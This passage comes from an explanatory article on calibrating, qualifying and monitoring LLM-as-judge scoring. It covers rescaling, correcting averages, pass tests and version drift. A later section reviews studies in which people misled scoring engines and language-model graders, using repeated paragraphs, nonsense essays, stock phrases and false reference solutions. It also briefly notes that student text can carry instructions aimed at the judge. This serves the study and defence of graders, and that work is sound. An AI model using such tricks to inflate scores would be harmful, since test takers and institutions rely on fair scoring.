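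Morandi's curve is built from paths that cannot cross, so it keeps the judge's order apart from a little random noise. Its higher Pearson correlation therefore does not mean that it ranked responses better. Pearson correlation rises when a curved relationship becomes straighter, even if the order stays the same.

The experiment shows how the two methods work more than how much they would help in practice. Morandi used GPT-4's scores in place of human scores and simulated the judge by distorting them, deliberately including a bend that a straight-line correction could not remove. Even so, the flexible correction with 1,500 labels reduced the error by only another 0.04 points. A developer with that many human scores for one question could instead fine-tune a model, which can also improve the order.

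### Rescaling compared with showing examples

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that rescaling a judge's scores did not help as much as showing it human-rated examples. The judges rated 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam on four criteria, such as clarity and accuracy. The researchers took two judges they had already trained on human ratings and preferences and fitted a separate linear conversion for each criterion. The table shows the correlation with human ratings on the remaining answers, with all four criteria pooled.

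| Human-rated answers used for rescaling | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

A trained version of Sarvam-M that saw three human-rated examples in its prompt reached a correlation of 0.184. Examples also helped the models before any training, raising the correlation from 0.106 to 0.184 for Sarvam-M and from 0.124 to 0.166 for Gemma 3. Aya Expanse barely improved, from 0.011 to 0.019.

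This result can be consistent with Sunkavalli's because the two studies measured different things. Sunkavalli measured error in points, which falls when a conversion removes the judge's severity. Mukherjee and colleagues measured correlation, which severity doesn't affect. A conversion could therefore have brought the health ratings much closer to the human scores without the improvement appearing in the table.

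The correlations change only because the researchers pooled four criteria after converting each one separately, which alters the level and spread of one criterion's scores relative to another's. With few answers and such weak correlations, a fitted line can slope downward by chance and reverse the judge's ranking of the answers on a criterion. This probably explains why rescaling with 10 answers did so much harm.

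Scored examples influence the judge before it scores an answer, so they can change which answers it rates higher. Examples and conversion therefore correct different faults, and a developer can use both. Conversion should come last because adding or changing examples can alter the judge's severity and make an earlier conversion wrong.

### Placing a response among exemplars

A developer can also avoid the judge's scale altogether by asking whether a new response is better or worse than exemplars with known scores. The Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a score. It gives each response a strength, and the probability that response i beats response j is:

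P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

The developer first has the judge compare exemplars with each other, to learn how strength depends on the human score. Suppose an exemplar wins 75% of its comparisons with exemplars scored one point lower. Its odds of winning are then 3 to 1, so strength triples with each point, and a response with a score of q has a strength of 3^q.

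Now suppose the judge compares a new essay with 40 exemplars, ten at each of four score levels.

| Exemplars' score | New essay's wins out of 10 | Expected wins if the essay is a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

The best estimate is the score at which the expected number of wins equals the actual number. The model predicts 20 wins for a score of 3.5, which is too few, and 24 for a score of 4, which matches, so the essay gets a 4. The standard error is about a third of a point if the comparisons are independent. They may not be, since one peculiarity of the essay could affect all 40.

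Severity largely cancels out in this method because a judge that is hard on the new essay is equally hard on the exemplars, but other faults do not cancel out. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* lists three known biases in such comparisons: judges may favor longer answers, answers from their own model family, or answers in a particular position. Running each comparison in both orders reduces the position bias, but a judge that prefers long essays will still place a long, weak essay too high.

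Unlike a conversion, placement collects new judgments, so it can produce a different order from direct scoring. That order may or may not be closer to the human one, depending on the judge, and 40 comparisons take far more computation than one score.

### Correcting an average

A company that wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are correct does not need the right verdict on each one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the overall share with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

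true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the proportion of incorrect answers that it rejects. Both can be estimated by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a smaller set. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the judge accepts 60% of answers. The true share of correct answers is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which is 50%. The formula can't correct individual verdicts, because it doesn't identify which answers the judge wrongly accepted.

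The correction makes the result less precise because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. The approximate variance of the corrected share is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the share of the n judged answers that the judge accepted, θ is the corrected share, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The human-labeled set contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labeled answers of each kind, the 95% margin in the example is about 10 percentage points. Without the correction, the margin would seem to be only 3 points around 60%, a range that excludes the true value.

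If people had instead checked 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points, so using the judge made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favorable case, when half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

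A simpler correction, which prediction-powered inference uses, shifts the judge's average for the whole group by the mean difference between human and judge verdicts in the labeled set. This offset can be more precise, but it fails if the share of correct answers in the labeled set differs from the share in the new answers. If 75% of the labeled answers are correct, the judge above accepts 75% of them because its two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the offset is zero. If only 50% of the new answers are correct, the judge accepts 60% and the corrected estimate stays at 60%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 50%.

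Numerical scores have the same problem. Among the five essays, the judge's score rises by an average of 0.4 points for each extra human point. If another class had a human average of 18 instead of 15, the judge's average would rise by only 1.2 points, to 12.2. Regression would convert this to 16.9 and linear equating to 17.4, both below 18. Dividing the 1.2-point rise by 0.4 recovers the full 3-point rise. This steeper conversion is right for the class average, but it would exaggerate the differences between individual students.

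Both the Rogan–Gladen formula and this steeper conversion assume that the judge's scores relate to quality in the same way for the new responses as for the labeled ones. This assumption fails if the new responses were selected because the judge scored them highly.

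## Qualification tests and repeated checks

Once a developer has chosen a prompt, exemplars and a score conversion, a qualification test can help determine whether the AI judge is accurate enough to use. The test can be the same kind human raters take, in which the judge scores unseen responses that experts have already scored.

A pass applies only to the kind of response, the rubric and the version of the judge tested, including its prompt, settings and score conversion. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English essays too low by an average of 19% of the score range. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays, ranked sixth of eleven on the English ones. The two collections differ in language, rubric and writers, so the cause is unclear, but a test on one would have poorly predicted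 results on the other. A pass also does not cover responses written to deceive the judge, unless the test included some.

### Short tests and lucky passes

Suppose a judge passes if it gives exactly the expert score to at least 80% of the test responses. If the results for different responses are independent, its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from the pass mark to n

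Here n is the number of test responses, k is the number of matches, and p is the judge's true agreement rate over all responses of this kind. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing "8 of 10" | Chance of passing "80 of 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 2% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

The short test passes more than a third of judges that agree with experts only 70% of the time, and it fails 7% of those that agree 90% of the time. The long test rarely makes either mistake, but it is unreliable for judges whose true agreement rate is close to the pass mark. The developer would have to require 87 matches out of 100 to keep the chance that a judge with a true rate of 80% passes by luck below 5%.

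The test needs 100 different responses. If a judge scores ten responses ten times each and gives each one much the same score every time, the 100 results will mostly repeat the first ten.

### Keeping the best of 27 prompts

A prompt is much more likely to pass by luck when a developer tests many and keeps the best. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each of their models. If 27 prompts all had a true agreement rate of 70% and their results were independent, the best one would probably score above 70% by chance.

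| | One prompt | Best of 27 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing "8 of 10" | 38% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of matching all 10 scores | 3% | 54% |
| Chance of passing "80 of 100" | 2% | 36% |
| Average number of matches out of 100 | 70 | About 79 |

On new responses, the winning prompt would fall back to about 70 matches out of 100. Real prompts give less extreme results because the same model scores the same responses each time, so the prompts tend to match or miss on the same responses. Some prompts may also be better than others. But the winner's score is still too high on average, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the lead was luck.

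The remedy is to use one set of responses to choose the prompt and another to test only the chosen prompt. McCaffrey and colleagues give the same rule for automated scoring at ETS, where only the final model may be tested on the evaluation sample. They also advise that everyone with an interest in the result agree on the thresholds before the evaluation. Otherwise, people can choose a threshold they already know the judge meets.

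### PRMSE and the ETS thresholds

PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, allows for error in the human scores. It compares the judge with the human true score, the average score that a response would get from all possible trained raters. Nobody can observe this average, but two independent human scores per response are enough to estimate how much error one score contains:

PRMSE = 1 − (MSE − Vₑ) / (Vₕ − Vₑ)

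MSE is the average squared difference between the judge's scores and single human scores. Vₕ is the variance of single human scores, and Vₑ is the part of that variance due to rater error. Half the average squared difference between two independent human scores estimates Vₑ. A PRMSE of 1 means the judge always gives the true score, and 0 means it does no better than giving every response the average human score.

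In the fictitious ETS writing test, for example, human scores have a standard deviation of 0.96, so Vₕ is 0.92. If we treat the QWK of 0.79 between human raters as their reliability, this variance consists of 0.73 real variance and 0.19 error. A new scoring engine has an MSE of 0.36, so its PRMSE is 1 − (0.36 − 0.19) / 0.73, or 0.77. The guide gives 0.76, probably because of rounding. If the engine's average was right and it then scored every essay half a point lower, its MSE would rise by 0.25 and its PRMSE would fall to about 0.42.

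The disattenuated correlation also allows for error in the human scores, but it does not reflect the judge's severity. It is the correlation between judge and human scores divided by the square root of the human reliability. For the new engine, this is 0.78 / √0.79, or 0.88, and it would not change if the engine scored every essay half a point lower. McCaffrey and colleagues consider the square of this correlation suitable when a later step will rescale the scores.

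They suggest these thresholds for PRMSE:

- **Above 0.95:** the automated scores can replace human scores for most purposes.
- **Below 0.70:** there is very little evidence that the scores measure what the rubric describes.
- **In between:** the threshold should depend on how much the case for the scores rests on agreement with people, how the program will use them, and how much harm errors could do.

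The 0.70 threshold comes partly from human scoring, where programs often require at least that level of reliability, so the machine must meet the same minimum standard as a person.

In the fictitious social studies test, only one of five questions reaches the 0.80 threshold for the squared disattenuated correlation. The worst question scores 0.30, even though human raters agree on it with a QWK of 0.85. The question about Rose shows the same pattern.

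Other common criteria are a QWK of at least 0.70 with human scores, a drop of less than 0.10 from the agreement between two humans, and a difference in averages of less than 0.10 or 0.15 human standard deviations. Most unanchored judges would fail the last criterion badly. On the Portuguese essays, 0.15 standard deviations is about 27 points. Of Sunkavalli's twelve judges, only Nova 2 Lite was that close to the human average, and its QWK was just 0.33.

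A system can meet its qualification criteria and still have a fault that the criteria don't cover. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*, required a correlation above 0.80 with human scores and discrepancies on fewer than 10% of scripts. With 2,394 test takers, the system had a rank correlation of 0.87 and a discrepancy rate of about 1.5%. But it never gave more than 28 out of 32, while human markers gave scores up to 32. The system is a model trained on human scores, not a prompted judge. Coniam and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected it to drift less than a generative model.

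### Further evidence for generative models

Agreement statistics do not show why a judge agrees with people. In older scoring engines, experts can inspect the features that produce a score, such as grammar or organization, and compare them with the rubric. A large language model has billions of parameters and offers no such view, so Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, ask for more evidence from it than from an older engine. Their list includes:

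- a written justification for the choice of model, prompt, examples and any fine-tuning
- expert review of responses and their scores at every score level
- expert review of the reasons the model gives for its scores
- correlations with the student's results on other parts of the test and on other tests
- comparisons with human scores for different groups of test takers
- repeated scoring of the same responses over time

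Casabianca and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 1,581 essays from three tests. Its QWK with human scores was 0.76 on the GRE, 0.67 on Praxis, a test for future teachers, and 0.55 on TOEFL. ETS's older engine, e-rater, did better on all three, with 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60. Content experts judged GPT-4's reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. The researchers did not rescore essays at different times, and their sample was too small to compare groups of test takers. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to use GPT-4's scores in high-stakes tests without e-rater or human scores. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer one would need the same evidence.

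### Replacing one human annotator

Many research projects have no agreed pass mark, only a few people who label the same items and often disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge could replace one of these people. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three experts and the judge score 100 essays. The researcher sets aside expert A and checks, for each essay, whether A's score or the judge's is closer to the other two experts' scores. Say the judge is closer on 20 essays, A is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 75% of essays, and A does at least as well as the judge on 80%.

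The judge does not have to beat A, because it is cheaper. The test gives it an allowance, ε, of 0.2 when it is compared with experts, 0.15 with skilled annotators and 0.1 with crowdworkers. The test statistic is:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

A's advantage over the judge, d, is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. The difference on each essay is 1 if A is closer, −1 if the judge is closer and 0 if they tie. The standard deviation of these differences, s, is 0.67. With n = 100 essays and an allowance of 0.2, t is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.067, or about −2.2. This is low enough for the judge to win against A, before a correction for testing several experts. With 50 essays and the same proportions, t would be only −1.6, and the judge would not win. It would also not win with 100 essays and an allowance of 0.1.

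The researcher repeats this with each expert, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them. A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. How much worse depends on ε, which the researcher chooses based on costs rather than deriving it statistically.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Results differed even between aspects of one task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on color features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. On SummEval, no model passed without examples, but two passed with four human-labeled examples in the prompt. The researchers attribute this to a closer match with the human distribution of scores. The two judges' correlations with human scores also rose, from 0.42 to 0.57 and from 0.49 to 0.60, so a better match in level and spread probably doesn't fully explain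 the improvement.

The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures the change in agreement among the three. The judge passes if the results rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by no more than 0.04. About 100 items are often enough.

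With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. Counting every combination that passed with at least one prompting technique raised the number to 95. Some of the extra passes may be due to better prompts and others to luck, as with the 27 prompts above. Testing on a new set of items would show which passes can be repeated.

A dataset of images with known correct labels provides some support for the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But a pass means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The physics markers in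 Yeadon and colleagues' study barely agreed on a ranking, so they would probably not meet that threshold.

### A second trained rater as the standard

Sunkavalli's ASAP comparison used a simpler standard, which required a judge's typical error to be smaller than the typical difference between two trained raters. Even the best judge met it on only one of the four sets.

The one success, on set 8, was narrow. The judge's error was 4% smaller than the difference between human scores, and with 350 essays, chance can easily change such a figure by about 4%. It was also the best of eleven results on the same essays, so it needs a retest on new ones. However, this test used the judges' unconverted scores. Part of the judges' error was severity, which a conversion could reduce, so the three failures do not show that judges would fail with converted scores.

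### Screening judges without known scores

Expert scores are expensive, so DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose weeding out bad judges before experts score anything. After choosing what to measure, the developer:

1. looks for missing, impossible or constant scores
2. compares judges that run on local computers with commercial ones
3. checks whether judges favor models from their own family
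4. checks whether the choice of model depends on which judge scored it

Experts then grade responses independently, and the developer compares the remaining judges' grades with theirs. DeShong and colleagues have not yet done this last step.

They tried the other steps on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, with three local and two commercial judges. The checks found that some coaching answers had been cut off, and that one commercial judge had warned of false statements without support from any other judge. These findings were useful and required no expert time.

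Comparing judges with each other provides much weaker evidence because, as DeShong and colleagues acknowledge, judges can agree and still be wrong. All eleven of Sunkavalli's judges scored the English essays too low, so a judge that matched the human scores would have looked like an outlier.

The decision rule also makes a bad judge more likely to pass when the sample is small. It keeps a local judge if its agreement with the commercial judges is not detectably different from their agreement with each other, and with few responses, almost no difference is detectable. The alternative annotator test instead requires evidence in the judge's favor, so a small sample makes it harder to pass.

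### When the version changes

An AI judge can change suddenly when its provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 Portuguese essays, measuring the shifts in scores in points out of 1,000.

| Change | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
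| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would explain. None of the correlations fell, so a developer who tracked only correlation would have missed them. QWK changed in most cases, but not when one Llama model replaced the other as judge, even though the scoring went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too severe.

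If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even if their writing had not changed. Fitting a new offset for each version on 100 human-scored essays removes this false decline on average, and the remaining error in any one case would usually be within 13 points.

The provider can also withdraw a model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. Developers who host a model themselves have more control over such changes, though Casabianca and colleagues recommend monitoring these models too.

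### A 20-essay monitor

To detect a change in severity, the developer can have the old and new versions score the same essays and test whether the average difference is zero. This requires no human scores, but the developer must store the old version's scores before that version becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point shift between versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays.

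The test uses the same t statistic as NAEP's trend scoring. With 20 essays, t must be above 2.09 or below −2.09 to raise an alarm at the usual 5% level. The standard deviation of the changes on individual essays, s, ranged from 47 to 104 points across pairs of models.

Even with the smallest s, the standard error of the average change is 47 / √20, or 10.5 points. The average change in the sample must therefore exceed 2.09 × 10.5, or 22 points, to raise an alarm. If the true shift is 19 points, the sample average exceeds this limit only about 40% of the time. If s were 104, the limit would be 49 points and the chance of an alarm about 12%.

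With 100 essays and an s of 47, the standard error falls to 4.7 points and the limit to about 9, so a 19-point shift is easy to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting a shift of size D, the developer needs roughly (3.24 × s / D)² essays, or about 65 for a 19-point shift. Whether testing that many essays is worth the effort depends on how the scores will be used. A 19-point shift is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is close to the stricter ETS limit for a difference in averages.

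Monitoring QWK is less effective. With the same rate of false alarms, it caught the 133-point shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50. It also requires human scores, and a change in QWK doesn't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

A developer who runs the 20-essay monitor every week at the 5% level will get two or three false alarms a year on average, even if the judge never changes. A sensible response to an alarm is to score a larger set before changing anything. If the larger set confirms the shift, the new version of the judge needs a new score conversion and its own qualification test on unseen responses.

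Rescoring a fixed set of essays cannot reveal every problem, because students and questions also change. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of new scores with earlier ones and having people score a sample of current responses. These checks work best alongside the fixed essays. If the judge still gives the fixed essays the same scores but its scores on new work match human scores less closely, either the responses or the human standard has probably changed.

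## Responses written to deceive the scorer

A judge can score ordinary responses well and still give a high score to one written to mislead it. A response is deceptive if its author is trying to get a higher score than it deserves.

Many deceptive responses have features that usually go with good work, such as length, rare words or a polished structure, but lack its substance. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, recalls a batch of student essays at Brooklyn College that repeated the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers noticed the repetition, but Perelman expects that scoring software would have rewarded the connecting words.

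Other responses contain instructions to the judge. A prompted language model receives the developer's instructions and the student's text together, so these passages could affect the score. Older scoring engines only measure features of the text, so they have no instructions for a student to override.

Honest responses can also look suspicious if they are unusual. For example, a machine might treat a student's humor or symbolism as off-topic. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* suggests that the machine may be right if the task only asks for an argument based on given facts. The rubric should settle such cases, because neither a person nor a model can see the writer's intentions.

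A better scoring scale cannot address every kind of cheating. A student who submits a chatbot's essay does not deserve its score, even if the score is right for the essay. *AI-generated Essays* (2024), a study of model-written answers to GRE questions, therefore treats scoring such essays and detecting them as separate problems.

### Exemplars, referral and detection

McCaffrey and colleagues recommend training human raters with exemplars that show how to score off-topic or otherwise unusual responses, and when to pass one to a more expert rater. A scoring engine needs a detector that picks out atypical responses, including memorized ones, and sends them for separate handling. Developers should test the detector on known atypical responses and report the engine's performance on these separately from its general accuracy.

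The detectors in the guide's two fictitious tests check for simpler problems. The writing test's engine checks for essays that are blank, very short, off-topic or in the wrong language, while the social studies engine mainly checks for blank answers and the wrong language. Neither would catch a fluent, on-topic essay that makes no real argument.

Memorized text is harder to detect because it is usually good English. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses* (2025) addresses essays built from memorized templates and reproduces one from a website where students share course materials. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) of Pearson, which runs an English test, propose combining automatic detection with human review.

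Human review is important because deceptive responses are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 essays are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 90 deceptive essays and 198 honest ones. Giving every flagged essay a zero would mostly punish honest students, whereas having a person check them all would take 288 readings.

### How people misled essay-scoring engines

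ETS invited people to mislead its scoring engine, e-rater, before using it to score GRE essays. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing experts for essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The writers received a description of how e-rater worked, including cue words it detected. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, scored every essay from 1 to 6, or 0 if it was off-topic.

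Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, according to ETS's summary. Six of these scored only half a point above the readers' average, which could be ordinary disagreement. The other 20 scored at least one point too high, including eight that scored at least two points too high. Repeating whole paragraphs worked best. Writers also succeeded with faulty or rambling arguments that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

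Only 10 of the 24 essays written to score too low did so. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement by an American association of English teachers, reports that the essays that scored too low included subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. An honest writer might use these too, so the engine could penalize originality as well as reward imitation.

Across all 63 essays, e-rater's scores correlated with the two readers' scores at 0.42 and 0.37, while the readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.82. The essays were written by well-informed experts, so the study doesn't show how often students would manage to deceive e-rater. ETS later added filters for off-topic and repetitive essays. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short account of the original study, reports that newer versions send repetitive essays straight to human raters. In 2008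 ETS began using e-rater alongside human raters on the GRE.

Perelman and three students then showed that an essay did not need to make sense to score well. In 2014 they built a program that turned a few keywords into long passages of nonsense. Perelman submitted its essays to an ETS practice website, where 16 of 38 received the top score of 6 and none scored below 4. On his web page *BABEL Generator*, Perelman reports another essay, not counted among the 38, that received a 0. Of the 16 top-scoring essays, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, so length probably contributed to their scores. On the real GRE, a human rater would probably have caught these essays.

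*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes the detector ETS built in response to these essays. Perelman objects that no student could run the Babel program during an exam, and that e-rater still scored the flagged essays fairly well. In one set of 20,000, about three-quarters received a 5. These scores matter less if a person reviews every flagged essay. The more serious concern is that a detector built for one program's output may miss the deceptive essays students actually write.

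Some evidence, though ambiguous, suggests that students benefit from imitation. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. The researchers suggested that some students may have memorized long passages. Perelman also notes that e-rater misses many errors with articles such as "a" and "the", which could raise these scores without any deception.

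Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argue that as automated scoring spreads to more important tests, testing organizations must investigate and manage the risk that test takers will write responses to deceive the scorer. An ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), describes a way to measure this risk. The engine scores a set of responses, a program alters each one to imitate a gaming strategy, and the engine scores the altered versions. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how many points the strategy gains.

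### Tests on language-model graders

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, used this method on a grader built with GPT-5 models. Students taking the test describe how they would handle difficult situations, such as a dispute in a group project. The language model identifies relevant features in each answer, and a regression fitted on human scores turns these features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers that had originally scored 3.11 on average.

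| Alteration | Change in average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the situation | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | +0.17 | 0.16 |
| Use the answer for another question on the same skill | −0.73 | −0.62 |
| Use the answer for a question on a different skill | −1.42 | −1.33 |

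Padding did not help, and repetition lowered scores. Ravindran and Choi (2025) found the opposite with another scoring system in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*. According to Walsh and Ivan, repeating a response raised that system's score by an average of 0.93 points on a 1–6 scale. The two tests measure different things, so the contrast does not prove that newer models are harder to fool.

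The stock phrase raised the average score slightly, but it may have helped weak answers more. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which would happen if low scores rose more than high ones. Students with weak answers also have the most reason to memorize such phrases.

The results for off-topic answers are less reassuring than they look because each answer's score is compared with the one it earned on its own question, while a student with nothing relevant to write might otherwise get a 1. Answers moved to another question on the same skill still averaged 2.38, and only 13% received the minimum score. Memorizing a good answer could therefore raise a weak student's score.

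The grader tolerated poor spelling. Randomly changing 30% of the characters made the text barely legible but lowered the average score by only 0.13 points. This tolerance protects honest students on a test that is not about writing. Walsh and Ivan tested one system and work for the company that runs the test, so the results need checking on other graders.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Two language models answered difficult questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, under ordinary instructions and under instructions meant to game the judge. The gaming answers received lower average scores, except when a small Gemma model judged GPQA Diamond. The gaming instructions may also have made the answers worse, so the lower scores do not show how strictly the judges treated the manipulation.

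### When the model solution is wrong

A judge can check a plausible response against a reference answer, but it may also follow a reference that is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. Five models marked each answer with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution, made for example by reversing the sign or doubling the main number. The table compares the average of the five models' marks with the human marks.

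| Solution in the prompt | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Correct | 8.3% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| False | 31.6% | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The false solutions made the models mark correct answers as wrong. On the 652 questions where people had given full marks, each model withheld, on average, between roughly 29% and 60% of the marks. Using all five models together did not help, because they all saw the same false solution. The average error was almost the same as the 32.0% for a single model.

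The models behaved this way partly because the prompt told them to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly. Anyone who supplies a reference should therefore check it as carefully as they would a consensus score.

The fall in correlation from 0.85 to 0.77 is larger than chance would explain, although Yeadon and colleagues describe the ranking as intact. For Grok 4.1, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Some of the remaining agreement may have little to do with quality, because there was only one answer per question and the questions carried different numbers of marks. If the researchers ranked raw marks, answers to four-mark questions would tend to rank above answers to one-mark questions even if the judge could not tell good answers from bad.

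Giving AI judges a correct solution can protect against answers that only look right, but it can also make the judges less fair to unusual honest answers. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, mostly wrong numbers presented in a convincing scientific form. With the solution, this happened with only two answers. But the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Some of these were reasonable estimates, or used different rounding or wording.

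In the experiment, the false solution came from the developer, who told the models to rely on it. A student's answer has no such authority, so the experiment does not measure what happens when a response tries to instruct the judge. Walsh and Ivan did not test such responses either. It seems sensible to mark clearly where the student's text begins and ends, and to tell the judge to treat all of it as material to score. Only a test on the judge in question can show whether that is enough.

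### Exemplars of deceptive answers

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether examples of deception help. The paper studies ACTA, a program that marks short medical answers as correct or incorrect. ACTA finds the most similar answer in a collection of human-scored answers. If the two are similar enough, it gives the new answer the same verdict, so the collection works much like a set of exemplars.

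The researchers generated three kinds of deceptive answer that a student who didn't know the diagnosis might write. They added some to ACTA's training data, labeled as incorrect. The table shows how many of the remaining answers ACTA accepted, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Deceptive answer | ACTA before | ACTA trained on all three kinds | ACTA trained on the other two kinds | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
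| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the patient's case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Correct and incorrect diagnoses together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Training ACTA on all three kinds of deceptive answer helped against each of them, and ACTA remained about as accurate on real answers. The training also helped against two kinds that ACTA had not seen, but not against copied words. A program generated all the deceptive answers, so the test answers probably resembled the training answers more than real students' attempts would.

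GPT-4 received no such training and marked only 100 answers of each kind. It did best overall when the prompt contained just the question and the student's answer. Adding sample correct answers did not help, but these samples did not show what a deceptive answer looks like.

The experiment therefore does not show whether deceptive exemplars would help a prompted judge. They would probably help against the tricks they illustrate, but less certainly against others. They could also make the judge harsher on honest work, since Ahmad and colleagues found that a judge can copy the balance of verdicts in its examples. A developer should check both effects.

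### Rubric revision and score conversion

None of these studies compares a judge's resistance to deception before and after a rubric revision, so the effect of revision can only be inferred. A calibration round fixes faults that show up in the responses being scored. If those responses are all honest, nobody will notice that the judge accepts a list of contradictory diagnoses. If the set includes such a list, the developer can add a rule to score it as incorrect.

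But precise rules can also be easier to exploit. For example, a student could satisfy the revised rubric by copying two details from a passage. Choosing a revision only because it raises agreement on honest responses could therefore make deception easier.

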